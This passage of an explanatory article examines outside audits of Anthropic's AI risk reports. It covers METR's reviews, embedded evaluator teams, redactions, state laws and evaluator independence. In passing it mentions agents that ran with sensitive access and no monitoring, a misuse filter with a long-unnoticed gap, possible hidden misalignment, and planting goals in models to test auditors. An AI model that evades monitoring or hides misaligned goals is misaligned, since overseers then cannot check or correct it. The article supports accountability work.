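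The terms of METR's review were also weak, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed only minor wording and some points of method, not their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a company with a veto could block the harshest reviews, so a run of moderately critical published reviews would be poor evidence that no harsher one existed.

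### How the review scores on the four levels

The researchers proposed the levels nine months before the review appeared, so any grade for the review is unofficial. The table compares the review with a second piece of METR's work, published on 5 November, on the risks of automated AI research, where AI systems help to build their successors.

| | Misalignment review, October | Work on automated research, November |
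|---|---|---|
| Material | Anthropic's internal risk report | Private version of the report, test scores of unreleased models and other internal data |
| Interviews with staff | None | Yes |
| Time | "Relatively lightweight" | About 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
| Unofficial grade | Partly level 1 | Between levels 1 and 2 |

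The October review falls short of level 1 on access, since that level includes testing the model and interviewing staff. It does fit level 1 in another respect, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied on Anthropic's account of its own evidence. It could generously be rated level 1, as the researchers rated METR's 2025 review, but that review drew on more material.

Even an expert document review can also miss problems that the developer hasn't recorded. The blog post on the August report mentions that a filter meant to stop misuse for chemical or biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. An auditor who read only Anthropic's documents during that time could not have learned about the gap, because nobody had written it down. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists other incidents that Anthropic disclosed, such as agents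 with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these incidents.

An auditor at level 2 would have had a chance of catching the problem, since she gets samples of logs. If a filter failed to run on 5% of requests, 60 randomly chosen log entries would include at least one failure about 95% of the time, but she would need permission to choose the entries herself.

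The November work suggests how more access can change a review's findings. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, an earlier review of the same subject by METR (2026) had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found that the company's evidence didn't establish it. The models had changed between the two reviews, so access probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

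### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team much deeper access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

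Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason. Because of the same concern about work for other companies, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

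Anthropic can no longer veto what this team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly but can't reveal the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with terms this good. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
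|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Under the review's terms, Anthropic could in principle block an unwelcome finding, and secrecy is easiest to justify on this subject. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

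OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Several assessors are less likely than one to miss a problem because of a blind spot. But if each sees only its own part of the company, none may be able to notice a problem that lies between those parts.

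The delays could matter a great deal, because a few more weeks could make a warning too late to act on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its October review covered models as they stood on 15 July and appeared 97 days later, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model.

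On the four-level scale, the METR team's access could support a level 2 audit. Level 3 would require white-box access to all models and the authority to examine any area of concern. The team can't see the architecture, so it doesn't meet that standard.

### Redacted evidence

METR's November work shows how much of an audit's evidence can be removed before publication. The project was separate from the embedded team's and began earlier. Its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from AI.

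Chan and Huamani summarise the main results in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed this was largely due to help from AI. It confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. It also warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks, which are harder to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

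Readers can't check most of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty might have drawn different conclusions from it.

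METR could, however, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This at least lets readers distinguish conclusions backed by public evidence from those they must take on trust. But METR found that it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

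Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, worsening the risk METR was worried about.

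The safety argument for the redaction is plausible here, because anyone worried that AI development is moving too fast has a reason not to want the methods published. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much of it safety alone would justify. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had unusually strong reasons to care about what competitors and investors learned.

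European law handles a similar conflict over credit scores by sending the trade secret to an authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Level 3 of the four proposed assurance levels includes something comparable, an oversight body that would receive the unredacted audit and could examine the auditor's work. The public could then rely on a second reader who had no part in the original audit. The embedded teams have no such body, and the company itself judges which passages fall into the categories it may redact. METR can object, but nobody has the power to settle the dispute.

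### What US state laws require

All the access described so far is voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but a company can interpret a pledge in its own favor. Three states have passed laws that bind the largest developers.

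| Law | In force | What developers must do | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties | Every year from 2028 |

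New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

The disclosure laws help auditors even where they don't require audits. An auditor needs a stated claim or standard to check a company against, and a published safety framework provides one. But companies write their own frameworks, and a company that promises to test each model "where appropriate" will pass an audit more easily than one that promises 500 hours of testing by outside experts.

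According to the paper on assurance levels, the California and New York laws fully cover information security but only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended AI behaviour. Neither law covers risks such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A thorough audit limited to what these laws cover could therefore still omit some harms that worry the public.

A requirement for an annual audit doesn't determine how deep the audit must go. A few days spent reading a company's documents and a year of unrestricted access could both be called an "independent audit". Regulators could remove much of this ambiguity by specifying a level, as a hospital could when it buys a robot under IEEE 7001. The cost need not be an obstacle. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a level-2 audit at $1 million would take 0.2% of that revenue, and a level-3 audit at $5 million a year would take 1%.

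An annual schedule is harder to defend, because a company can release several models between two audits or change an existing model's safeguards within hours. The researchers want continuous monitoring at the higher assurance levels, so that an audit's conclusion lapses when the company makes a significant change.

### Whether METR is independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

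Money is the easiest of these concerns to answer, because METR states in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models). Chan and Huamani add that METR is funded by donations. Accountants, by contrast, take fees from the companies they audit. But METR can't do its work without access, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

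Social ties are harder to avoid. Few people can assess frontier models well, and many of those who can have worked with or know people at the companies. Excluding them all would leave auditors who are easier to mislead. The proposed rules for level 2 are more practical. They would require a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor, several sources of income for the auditor, and publication of the terms of each engagement. Level 3 would also forbid auditors from depending on a single client or selling consulting.

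Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or end the examination. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, which experts also raised as a concern with Reuters, and Anthropic could presumably ask METR's team to leave. Days before the October announcement, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic then moved some way towards METR's position, but it could still withdraw the terms it granted.

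Someone other than the company's managers could commission the audit. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. A state regulator that chose or approved the auditors would be a stronger solution, if it could find enough qualified people.

METR's published record is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called one report far from adequate, found another short of evidence and suggested that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold. But it also agreed each time that the risk was low, which is the finding most likely to make headlines. The record alone therefore can't show whether METR would have published the opposite conclusion. A much better test would come if METR found a high risk and Anthropic let the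 finding appear unchanged.

### Audits without consequences

An honest and well-informed audit can still be a formality if its result has no consequences. Anthropic had already published its own low rating when METR called the supporting report far from adequate. Neither the review nor any law required Anthropic to withdraw a model, strengthen its monitoring or rewrite the report.

Publicity does have some effect. METR later updated its May review, anticipating changes that it expected Anthropic to make to its public report. The review therefore seems to have improved the report, though that doesn't necessarily make the model safer. The conditions for medical use that Konrad and colleagues propose include a trigger that ends a system's use. A similar rule could require a developer to stop using a model for its most sensitive internal work until an auditor accepts specified parts of the safety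 case.

That rule would need to define "accepts". The researchers expect an auditor at level 2 to verify most or all aspects of a company's safety case, but for an argument like Anthropic's, "most" could mean five claims out of eight. A company could leave the three hardest unverified, probably including the claim about pervasive hidden misalignment. It would be better to name the claims that must pass and record, for each one, whether the auditor relied on the company's word, inspected the evidence or repeated the test. Few claims in the October review, if any, would fall in the last category.

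Regulators could also test the auditors, much as researchers plant goals in models to test whether investigators find them. With the regulator's knowledge, a company could change ten figures in a copy of its records, and the regulator could count how many the auditor found. An auditor who only read the documents would catch a false figure if it contradicted another one. If the company had changed a filter's measured success rate from 81% to 96% everywhere it appeared, that auditor would have nothing to compare it with, but one who reran the measurement would probably notice.
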